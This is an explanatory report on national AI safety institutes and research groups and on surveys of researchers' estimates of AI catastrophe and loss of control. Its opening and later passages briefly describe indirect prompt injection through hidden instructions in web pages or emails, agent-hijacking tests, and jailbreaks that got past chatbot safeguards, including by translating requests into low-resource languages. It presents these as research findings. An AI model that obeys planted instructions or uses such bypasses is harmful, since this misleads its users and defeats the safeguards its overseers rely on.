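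In 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and their colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken and partner organizations described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email. An AI assistant that reads the page may follow those instructions instead of its user's. The attack has become more serious as companies have given AI agents access to files, accounts and payment systems.

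Two Swiss universities have continued this line of work. At ETH Zurich, Florian Tramèr's group helped develop AgentDojo, which tests agents on 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email, and includes 629 security tests of whether they can be hijacked. At EPFL in Lausanne, Maksym Andriushchenko, Croce and Nicolas Flammarion showed in 2024 that fairly simple attacks, adapted to each model, could get past the safeguards of leading chatbots nearly every time. Andriushchenko now leads a group on AI safety and alignment at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, one of the few places in Germany with a team working on frontier safety.

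Germany publishes more safety papers than any other country in continental Europe, but the number of papers is a poor guide to where influential work happens. The Technical University of Munich's papers average 27.5 citations each, the lowest among the ten organisations with the most papers in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data, possibly because much German research concerns specialised engineering, such as the safety of driver assistance. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is the only European firm among the ten companies with the most papers.

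France created INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025. The secretariat for defence and national security helps to steer it. Like CnAISDA in China, INESIA is a network and not a new organisation, but its members were already technical bodies of the state. They include the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, and LNE, a laboratory that tests and certifies products. France could therefore start INESIA without recruiting new staff, but the institute relies on people whose agencies have other duties. Outside government, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a small non-profit in Paris, tests the safeguards companies place around their models and campaigns for international limits on AI.

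The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is mainly a regulator. It oversees the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and had about 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy specialists and engineers. It influences research mostly by commissioning it. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with modelling and testing risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. That is a small sum for a bloc of 27 countries, but it could matter because few European funders had paid specifically for work on loss of control, and because a regulator can require companies to cooperate with an evaluation.

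### Singapore and its highly cited papers

Singapore's government designated its AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The institute belongs to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had founded two years earlier with S$50 million. It works on testing models, deploying them safely and checking the content they produce. It has taken a particular interest in how models behave in languages other than English, which has practical importance in Singapore because the country has four official languages.

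Singapore has 165 papers in the most-cited tenth, which puts it seventh in the world, ahead of India, Italy and South Korea. These papers average 226.7 citations, the second-highest average among the ten leading countries, after the United States at 235.3. The institute can hardly be the reason, since it existed for only the last few months of the period covered, 2019 to 2024.

A few strong university groups are probably most of the explanation. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of the 165 papers published over six years, or 45 per cent. The total is fewer than 28 papers a year, which a handful of productive professors could account for. Singapore has long paid to recruit scientists from abroad, and its universities work in English, so a count of English-language papers includes nearly all of their output.

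Whole counting also helps Singapore. In 2023 a team led from Nanyang published one of the first systematic studies of jailbreaks, which sorted 78 prompts that could get past ChatGPT's safeguards into ten patterns. Singapore gets full credit for the study, although some co-authors were at universities in Australia and the United States. The subject also helped, because early work on jailbreaks was likely to be cited by the many researchers who followed.

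The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a small non-profit that offers desks, events and training to people who want to enter AI safety, much as Constellation does in Berkeley. It has no large research staff, so it will influence the field mainly through where its participants go to work.

### Japan, South Korea, India and Australia

Governments across the region have set up institutes since 2024, most with modest resources. The table includes Canada, France and Singapore for comparison.

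| Country | Institute | Start | Where it sits | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | industry department | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million for expansion |
| France | INESIA | January 2025 | network of state bodies | members' own staff |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for its parent centre |
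| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | about 30 staff in late 2025 |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | about 30 staff planned at launch |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | announced January 2025 | network of universities and partners | 205 million rupees for the wider safety programme |
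| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | announced November 2025 | industry department | A$29.9 million |

All these sums are far smaller than the C$300 million promised to LawZero. They can't be ranked exactly, because some cover an institute, others a parent body or a wider programme.

Japan's institute has mostly written guidance. In September 2024 it published two guides for companies that build or use AI, one on evaluating AI systems and the other on red-teaming them. In late 2025 the government said it wanted to double the institute's staff quickly and eventually reach about 200, the size of the British institute. Research groups elsewhere in Japan have worked on making models safer in Japanese. A team including scientists at RIKEN, a national research institute, built AnswerCarefully, a set of about 1,800 questions and reference answers for training Japanese-language models to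 handle dangerous requests. Translated American datasets miss hazards and insults that are specific to Japan.

South Korea put its AI safety institute inside a large state electronics laboratory. The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, describes it as a "sherpa" for safe AI rather than a regulator in *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026). Under that agreement, the Korean and Canadian institutes plan to share methods for evaluating frontier models and dealing with AI-generated content. Korean university research, like Japan's, has a local emphasis. For example, researchers at the technical university KAIST and the internet company Naver rebuilt an American test of social bias around Korean stereotypes because many of the original questions made no sense in Korea.

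India's AI safety institute has a small centre that gives work to universities and other partners. The government's first safety projects covered machine unlearning, bias, privacy and algorithm auditing, and later ones added deepfake detection. The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is among the better-known academic groups. Little of this work concerns loss of control. The cabinet approved 104 billion rupees for the national AI programme, of which about 0.2 per cent is for safe and trusted AI and most goes to computing power, start-ups and innovation centres.

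India's output has grown faster than that of any other large country, but its papers average 13 citations, compared with 39.8 for Canada's. This is partly because Indian papers are newer and have had less time to collect citations. If India's output grew at a steady rate, about 70 per cent of its papers date from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45 per cent of Canada's. But age can't explain why so few Indian papers are in the most-cited tenth, because that measure already adjusts for age.

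Citation counts also vary widely among Indian papers. The 100 Indian papers in the most-cited group average 161.9 citations, more than Italy's. The other 2,227 average about six, compared with about 16 for the equivalent Canadian papers. India therefore has a small number of groups whose work is widely cited and a much larger number of papers that are rarely cited. Universities in India have often rewarded staff and doctoral students for the number of papers they publish, which may encourage this pattern, though it would affect every subject, not only AI safety.

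Australia published about half as many safety papers as India, but they average 50.9 citations, slightly above the American figure and the highest among the ten countries with the most papers. The work is spread over several universities and CSIRO, the national science agency. Researchers at the University of Queensland helped the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build the AI Risk Repository, which collected more than 700 risks from 43 existing lists when it appeared in 2024. As in Singapore, none of this work came from the national institute, which in Australia had not yet begun operating.

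### Africa and Latin America

No African or Latin American country is in the Observatory's top ten for number of safety papers or for highly cited ones, and the research groups there are small. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers and studies the governance of severe AI risks, including what those risks would mean for countries that do not build frontier models. AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, runs courses and supports technical projects, and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub does similar work for students in Argentina. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University in the United States translated harmful requests into languages that are scarce in training data, including Zulu and Guarani. They got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time when they could try several languages for each request. The finding shows why speakers of these languages are useful to the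 field, although the study itself was done outside Africa and Latin America.

### A leading scientist, a government institute or a training hub

Within about 15 months of LawZero's launch, Bengio's reputation had helped it secure pledges worth six times the original budget of Canada's own safety institute. LawZero has produced an ambitious theory of safe design and some useful experiments. But Canada and Germany are putting most of their new safety money into one person's idea, which won't work if dangerous predictors turn out not to be rare or if nobody can rewrite the training data as required. Few other countries could copy this way of funding research, because few have a scientist with Bengio's reputation.

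A government institute is easier to set up, and it can do things that a non-profit cannot, such as handle classified information or advise ministers before a law is drafted. So far, most of the institutes in the table have produced guidance, small grants and tests carried out with partners abroad. This output is modest, but several of the institutes are less than two years old. They also follow their governments' priorities. Canada's institute received new money within days of a cyberattack, but no comparable emergency has drawn ministers' attention to loss of control.

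Training hubs cost the least, and their results are the hardest to see. A hub in Singapore or Cape Town might start a dozen good careers and get no credit in any national count, because papers by a graduate who takes a job in London are counted as British. Unless its graduates can find local jobs, a hub may also do more for the field than for its host country. Hubs probably work best alongside one of the other two routes.

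None of the three accounts for the strongest publication records. Universities in Singapore, Australia and Canada built those records before the countries' institutes or hubs could have had much effect. A government that wants influential papers soon would probably do better to fund professors who already work on attacks, robustness or interpretability. An institute or an organisation like LawZero makes more sense for testing an unreleased model under confidentiality, or for keeping 40 people on a single design for several years, because universities are less suited to that work.

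## What surveys show about researchers' estimates of catastrophe

No published survey appears to show how many researchers in China think an AI takeover is likely. The closest number comes from a worldwide survey in 2023. Among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, at least half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent or more. That group includes people from India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and some of them work in the United States. The question also covered outcomes other than takeover.

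Worldwide survey results depend heavily on what researchers are asked. In one recent survey, about half of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. In another from the same year, about one in 30 named existential risk as their main worry.

### AI Impacts' surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The third survey, in October 2023, was the largest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its methods. The researchers collected about 21,800 names from 2022 papers at five leading conferences and one journal. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each $50 to take part. The invitation described the topic only vaguely. Of those invited, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded.

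Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or time limit they specified.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
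| "future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The second question is the closest to a question about takeover because it excludes deliberate misuse, but it also covers other ways of losing control.

The answers to the second question are also too high to be consistent with the first. A catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet the mean estimate for it was 3.2 percentage points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Different people answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and people judge what they can easily imagine to be more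 likely.

Nearly all respondents also answered a more general question. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 per cent, but the mean was only 9 per cent. People may assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also assign probabilities to the others.

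In a question more directly relevant to takeover, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. The typical respondent therefore thought power-seeking systems less likely than not within 20 years, but could still have thought there was a 5 or 10 per cent chance of eventual catastrophe.

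AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. They analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the first question in the table, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across all three questions, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

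The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10 per cent, and a small shift can move the median from one to the other. The 2023 results imply that between 44 and 48 per cent of respondents across the three questions gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, so the increase to 51 per cent is only three to seven percentage points. Differences in who replied could explain some of that increase, since the response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent.

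The data were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

### Differences between regions

AI Impacts sorts respondents by where they took their first degree. In its 2016 survey of 352 researchers, those educated in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while those educated in North America expected it in 74. The estimates were 28 years for those educated in China and 76 for those educated in the United States. The difference was smaller by 2023, when Asian-educated researchers expected the same milestone 11 years earlier than all other respondents.

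These figures concern when very capable AI will arrive, and someone can expect it soon without fearing it. On catastrophe itself, AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers educated in Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment in 2023. The medians for those educated in the United States, Europe and Asia were all at least 5 per cent. These results don't suggest that worry about AI catastrophe is mainly American.

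Researchers educated in Asia also replied at only 84 per cent of the average rate. AI Impacts infers that an unbiased survey would have found somewhat more concern, because this group was more worried. That follows only if the Asian-educated researchers who did not reply think like those who did. Those who replied may have been more interested in the future of AI than those who did not.

The survey groups researchers by where they were educated, whereas the paper counts go by where they work, so a Peking University graduate at Google in California is in the Asian group. The European group includes people educated in Britain. The results are therefore better evidence of how views differ by researchers' origins than of opinion inside Asian or continental European laboratories. Emigrants might have adopted their American colleagues' worries, or their views might have been unusual before they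 left, so it isn't clear whether the results overstate or understate concern in those laboratories.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a more recent interview study, gives a different impression. Interviewers asked whether AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster. Interviewees who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism. A professor from China described the reaction to their posts on Weibo, a social network, as "people don't think it's possible", and said that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from applications. Several interviewees, particularly from Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism in Europe.

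These are a few people's impressions of what others think, and the study treats its international evidence as limited. Weibo users also differ greatly from authors at leading conferences. Both findings can be right, since a researcher might dismiss an intelligence explosion and still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster by a slower route.

### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), is often cited as evidence that researchers are not very worried about extinction. In June and July 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written AI preprints, and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 responses from people in at least 92 countries.

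The UCL survey's response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started it, but the responses analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the invitations. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 14 per cent of the people reached got to the last question. The UCL sample is larger, but its lower response rate leaves more room for nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't.

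The most relevant question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the survey team sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each reply. Only 3.4 per cent of replies mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come from how people use it. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls the result a corrective to media hype. She did most of the sorting and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

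The survey's categories make worry about losing control look rarer than it is, because they count "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent of replies) separately from "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4 per cent of replies, since some replies may fall into more than one category. A few people who wrote about malicious use may also have had engineered pandemics in mind. Even so, only a small minority put loss of control or extinction first.

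Of the respondents to the UCL survey who named a country, 8 per cent (about 300 people) worked in China and 29 per cent (nearly 1,100) lived in the European Union. O'Donovan and colleagues don't break down the answers about worries by country. A breakdown would be of little use for China, because the survey was available only in English and only about ten respondents there would have mentioned existential risk if they did so as often as everyone else. A figure for the EU would be more useful because it would be based on more people.

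### How one researcher can give both answers

A computer scientist in Nanjing might think there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity will permanently lose control to AI, probably decades from now, but worry more about the criminals who already use cloned voices to cheat old people, one of whom has just called her father. She would write "fraud" if the UCL team asked what worries her most, and "10 per cent" if AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Both answers would be true, but headlines about the UCL survey would include her in the 97 per cent who are not most worried about extinction, while headlines about the AI Impacts survey would include her among the many researchers who fear it.

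Her answers differ because worry depends on more than probability. She can worry more about a danger that is already here, or that threatens someone she knows, than about a worse one she considers unlikely. Another researcher might put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and still name it as the main worry, because nothing else would be as bad. It is therefore impossible to tell from the UCL figure how many people think catastrophe unlikely, or from the AI Impacts figure how many are preoccupied with it.

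*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, of whom 111 responded. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which makes sense if they think the danger is real but other people exaggerate it.

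### The argument over AI Impacts' questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at everything would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully.

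Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. The AI Impacts FAQ defends the surveys in more detail. The organisers asked similar questions in several ways, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent each time. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because the subject annoyed them. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 per cent.

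Dietterich is right that one question contained the assumption he disliked, but the assumption doesn't seem to have raised the estimates. The mean answer to that question was 9 per cent, lower than the means for the three questions in the table above, which did not include the assumption. His doubt that the answers came from careful analysis is harder to dismiss. People who had barely considered the subject also said 5 per cent, which is good evidence that activists didn't skew the sample but also suggests that many of the answers were quick guesses.

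Such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates about the size of existential risk from AI in two ways. In one version, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than in the other version. AI Impacts responds that this is a single, surprising result, and that someone who means 0.0001 per cent would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a great deal about the subject, and presumably know of other small risks, give similar or slightly higher numbers. These points reasonably support the view that many researchers see a real risk, but they are much weaker evidence that 5 per cent is closer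 to their considered opinion than 1 per cent.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. A slightly more specific question, about human inability to control AI, drew higher estimates. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the organisers had left out conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might have answered differently. Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk. AI Impacts replies that such funding has been easy to get, so it had little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on rewards meant to reduce bias.

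O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability, because it treats them as forecasters and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. Their own question avoids that problem, but it allows only one main worry, so it can't measure how many people consider a catastrophe possible. A risk that everyone ranked second would not appear in the results.

AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which disaster respondents had in mind when they gave a number. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total. If so, the rest would include permanent rule by machines, and perhaps also a dictatorship that used AI to keep people powerless forever. None of the three questions distinguishes between these outcomes.

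### Smaller and more specialised panels

Other surveys of experts have reached few people in Asia or have not asked about takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts can typically revise their answers after seeing the group's results. Of the 211 participants who gave a region, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe and 17 in Asia. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless developers introduce more safeguards, a figure that appears to come from the same study. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of the chance of takeover.

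In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3.9 per cent chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, according to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023). This strict definition excludes any takeover in which most people survive. AI Impacts also had doubts about the panel, because the organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert although he wasn't one.

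Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes the newest poll, a small survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Calling a major risk plausible is a much weaker claim than calling a disaster likely.

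Who is asked can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among conference authors surveyed in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but the gap probably arose mainly because people who attend an event about existential risk tend to be worried about it already. A show of hands at a safety forum in Beijing or Shanghai would be skewed in the same way.

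### Surveys in China

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, which Zeng Yi runs, conducted the survey that comes closest to measuring expert opinion inside China. It asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covered artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence. Corvino and Li (2024) summarise the results in *Survey*. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought strong AI could be achieved. Most did not expect it before 2050, and about 90 per cent reportedly expected it only after 2120.

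That last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest. If nine in ten had said "after 2120", it would be redundant to add that most had ruled out 2050, so one of the numbers may be wrong. The figure also conflicts with AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which researchers educated in China expected human-level machines within about 28 years. The broad definition of strong AI, or the inclusion of students, could explain part of the difference. Corvino and Li report views on whether and when such systems will arrive, but no estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

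The centre also asked a Chinese sample about pausing AI development. About 27 per cent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nearly 6 per cent wanted a six-month pause in all research on large models. Ninety-one per cent supported compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in public-facing services. Support for rules is weak evidence that people fear an AI takeover, since they might want rules because they worry about privacy or fraud.

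In April 2024, Corvino and Li polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each between 3 and 20 yuan. The poll covered students in general, not AI researchers, so it gives only a rough indication of how people around China's best-known AI departments think. Some respondents may become researchers or officials.

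The students were mostly optimistic, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", 17 per cent were concerned, 64 per cent were not, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Half thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, which means that many of them expected superhuman AI without being worried about it.

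Students in the poll ranked existential risk from AI differently depending on what it was compared with. Misaligned AI came last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when students ranked the risks of AI alone, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These results are compatible, since extinction by AI can seem remote compared with nuclear war but still more serious than biased software. Neither ranking measures how likely students think extinction by AI is.

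Respondents had to give their WeChat account to be paid, which may have made some cautious about political questions. Corvino and Li think this matters less for most of the questions about AI as a technology. They also found that Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were less likely than Peking University students to believe it would surpass human intelligence. If this difference is due to their knowledge of AI, Chinese researchers might be more sceptical than the students as a whole, though the AI Impacts results for researchers educated in Asia suggest the opposite.

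## Why researchers' views in China are hard to survey

To estimate how many AI researchers in China think an AI takeover is likely, a survey needs a list of those researchers, replies from most of those invited, questions that respondents understand as intended, and honest answers. Existing surveys meet none of these requirements. Ordinary sampling problems would leave the result very uncertain even if everyone in China spoke freely, although politics gets most of the attention.

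### Who is on the list

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey from people who have published at any of five conferences or in one journal, all of which publish in English. This excludes people who publish only in Chinese, as well as engineers who train models at companies and publish nothing. Omitting the engineers is probably worse for a question about AI takeover, because they see how the strongest models behave before anyone else does.

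The list also includes many people who have left Asia. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers whose organisers looked up the backgrounds of people who didn't reply. About 43 per cent of these non-respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12 per cent worked there, so more than two-thirds of those with Asian first degrees must have worked elsewhere. That proportion may be lower now, because Chinese universities have since become much more prominent at the main conferences.

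Some authors can't be reached. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found no email address for 8 per cent of the authors on their list, and another 1,607 addresses did not work, so around 15 per cent of the authors never had a chance to answer. The missing authors are probably younger than average, because university addresses often lapse when students graduate.

Survey designers also have to decide whether to study people who work in Chinese laboratories or people who grew up in China. They can identify the first group fairly well from authors' current employers, but papers seldom state where their authors grew up.

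### Who answers

Most people invited to take an AI survey don't answer, so their views are unknown. Suppose a share *r* of those invited answer, and a share *s* of those who answer put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If *u* is the unknown share among those who don't answer, the true share among everyone invited is *rs* + (1 − *r*)*u*. Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*).

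With *r* = 0.14, roughly the completion rate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and *s* = 0.40, the true share could be from 5.6 to 91.6 per cent. The width of this range depends only on the response rate, so inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 10 per cent replied and 51 per cent of the answers gave a risk of at least 10 per cent, so the true share is between about 5 and 95 per cent.

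The ends of such a range are very unlikely, because they require everyone who did not reply to hold the same view. More realistically, worried researchers may be somewhat more or less likely to reply than others. If 40 per cent of respondents are worried, the true share is 25 per cent if worried researchers are twice as likely to reply, and 57 per cent if they are half as likely.

Grace and her co-authors compared 369 people who answered in 2023 with 589 who did not, which gives some idea of how much response rates can differ between groups. Company researchers replied at 61 per cent of the average rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69 per cent. A twofold difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers would therefore be large but not implausible. The 84 per cent reported for Asia is harder to interpret. The paper applies it to people in Asia, but AI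 Impacts' FAQ applies it to people who took their first degree there, which is a very different group for a survey of opinion inside China.

Earlier surveys also heard less from Asian-educated researchers:

| Survey | Asian first degree, among those who replied | Asian first degree, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| 2019 | 39% | 43% |
| 2019, people contacted again from 2016 | 14% | 29% |

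The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and the others from *Forecasting AI Progress*. Chance could easily explain the small gap in 2016, but not the large one among the people contacted twice.

Senior people and company staff are also hard to reach. Researchers who replied to the 2016 survey averaged about 2,700 citations, compared with 4,500 for those who didn't. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers' plans to emigrate, also over-represented academics and people with less-cited work. A survey of researchers in China with the same pattern would reach many doctoral students but few of the people who run model training at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

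Statisticians can correct for such gaps by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. This works only if the company researchers who reply think like those who don't. Weighting also can't correct for differences that don't appear in public records, such as how much someone worries about AI. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why, but only 12 of the many thousands who had not replied used it. Two said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected the research to have, such as support for slowing AI or more attention to long-term risks than to present problems.

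The $50 payment raised the response rate in a pilot, but the organisers warned that people in some countries could only direct the money to charity, and the payment company did not allow certain participants to receive anything. If China was one of those countries, the payment would have been a weaker incentive there.

Dividing a survey's answers by country and question also leaves few in each group. If 100 researchers in China answer a question and 40 per cent of them report a high risk, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, even if the sample is random. A survey of 100 people in each of two countries could not reliably distinguish 40 per cent in one from 30 per cent in the other. Only a quarter of the people who answered AI Impacts' extinction questions in 2023 received the one about human inability to control AI. To get 100 answers to it from China,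 the organisers would have needed about 400 Chinese respondents, or roughly 2,900 invitations at the same response rate.

### Questions that mean the same in Chinese

Respondents also need to understand the questions as intended. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey was in English only, which avoided translation but made it harder for people uncomfortable in English to take part. A Chinese questionnaire would reach more people, but the central terms are all hard to translate precisely.

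The usual word for "takeover", *jieguan* (接管), suggests an authority taking charge, as when a regulator takes over a failing bank. *Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is an everyday word that also describes a skidding car or someone losing their temper. "Existential risk" is even harder to translate. *Shengcun fengxian* (生存风险) literally means "survival risk", which could be read as a threat to a company or a person's livelihood, while *cunzaixing fengxian* (存在性风险) is closer to the English but sounds like philosophy. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so any question about priorities that uses it is also ambiguous.

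In their student poll, Corvino and Li found no literal Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", so they used "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), which they thought conveyed a similar meaning. They worded the questions so that the answers should not depend on the language. But "transformative" describes an AI system's effect on society, while "frontier" describes how advanced it is compared with other systems, so today's best model is frontier AI even if it changes society very little.

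The meaning of "loss of control" is also unclear in English. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers on the subject often don't define control, and argues that humans could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Losing control also doesn't have to be catastrophic. In the 2025 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues compare it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Specialist terms don't solve the problem, because only 21 per cent of the experts in Field's survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

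Survey questions about AI takeover work better when they describe the scenario than when they name it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda drawn up by an international group of scientists, describes loss of control as advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A questionnaire could use that description, add that the situation is permanent, and ask separately whether most people survive. It would then measure something close to takeover without relying on the Chinese word *jieguan* ("take over").

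The team would still have to test the Chinese text. A second translator who hasn't seen the English original can translate it back into English to expose changes in meaning. The team can then ask a dozen or so researchers to think aloud as they answer, as AI Impacts did with its English questions. It can also give random halves of the sample different wordings, such as *shikong* and a full description. If the two produce very different numbers, the wording is affecting the answers. Randomly assigning bilingual researchers to a Chinese or an English version would show how much the language affects their answers.

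Some respondents may also have no estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked a professor in China who has published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues compare their personal estimates, or "p(doom)", over lunch. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor had not read *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which superhuman AI arrives during a race with China, and called it "too political".

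This is a single conversation, and the host who reported it did not name the professor. The contrast may also have less to do with China than with the American safety community, where people often discuss such probabilities casually. Many researchers in Munich or Toronto probably don't do so either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about 10 per cent of respondents worldwide had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

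People who have never estimated the probability of a catastrophe often pick a round number, or choose 50 per cent to mean "no idea". A survey can reduce this problem by offering "I have no estimate" as an answer and asking how confident people are in their figures. It could also ask for a comparison, such as whether catastrophe from AI is more or less likely than nuclear war this century, which people can answer without practice in using percentages.

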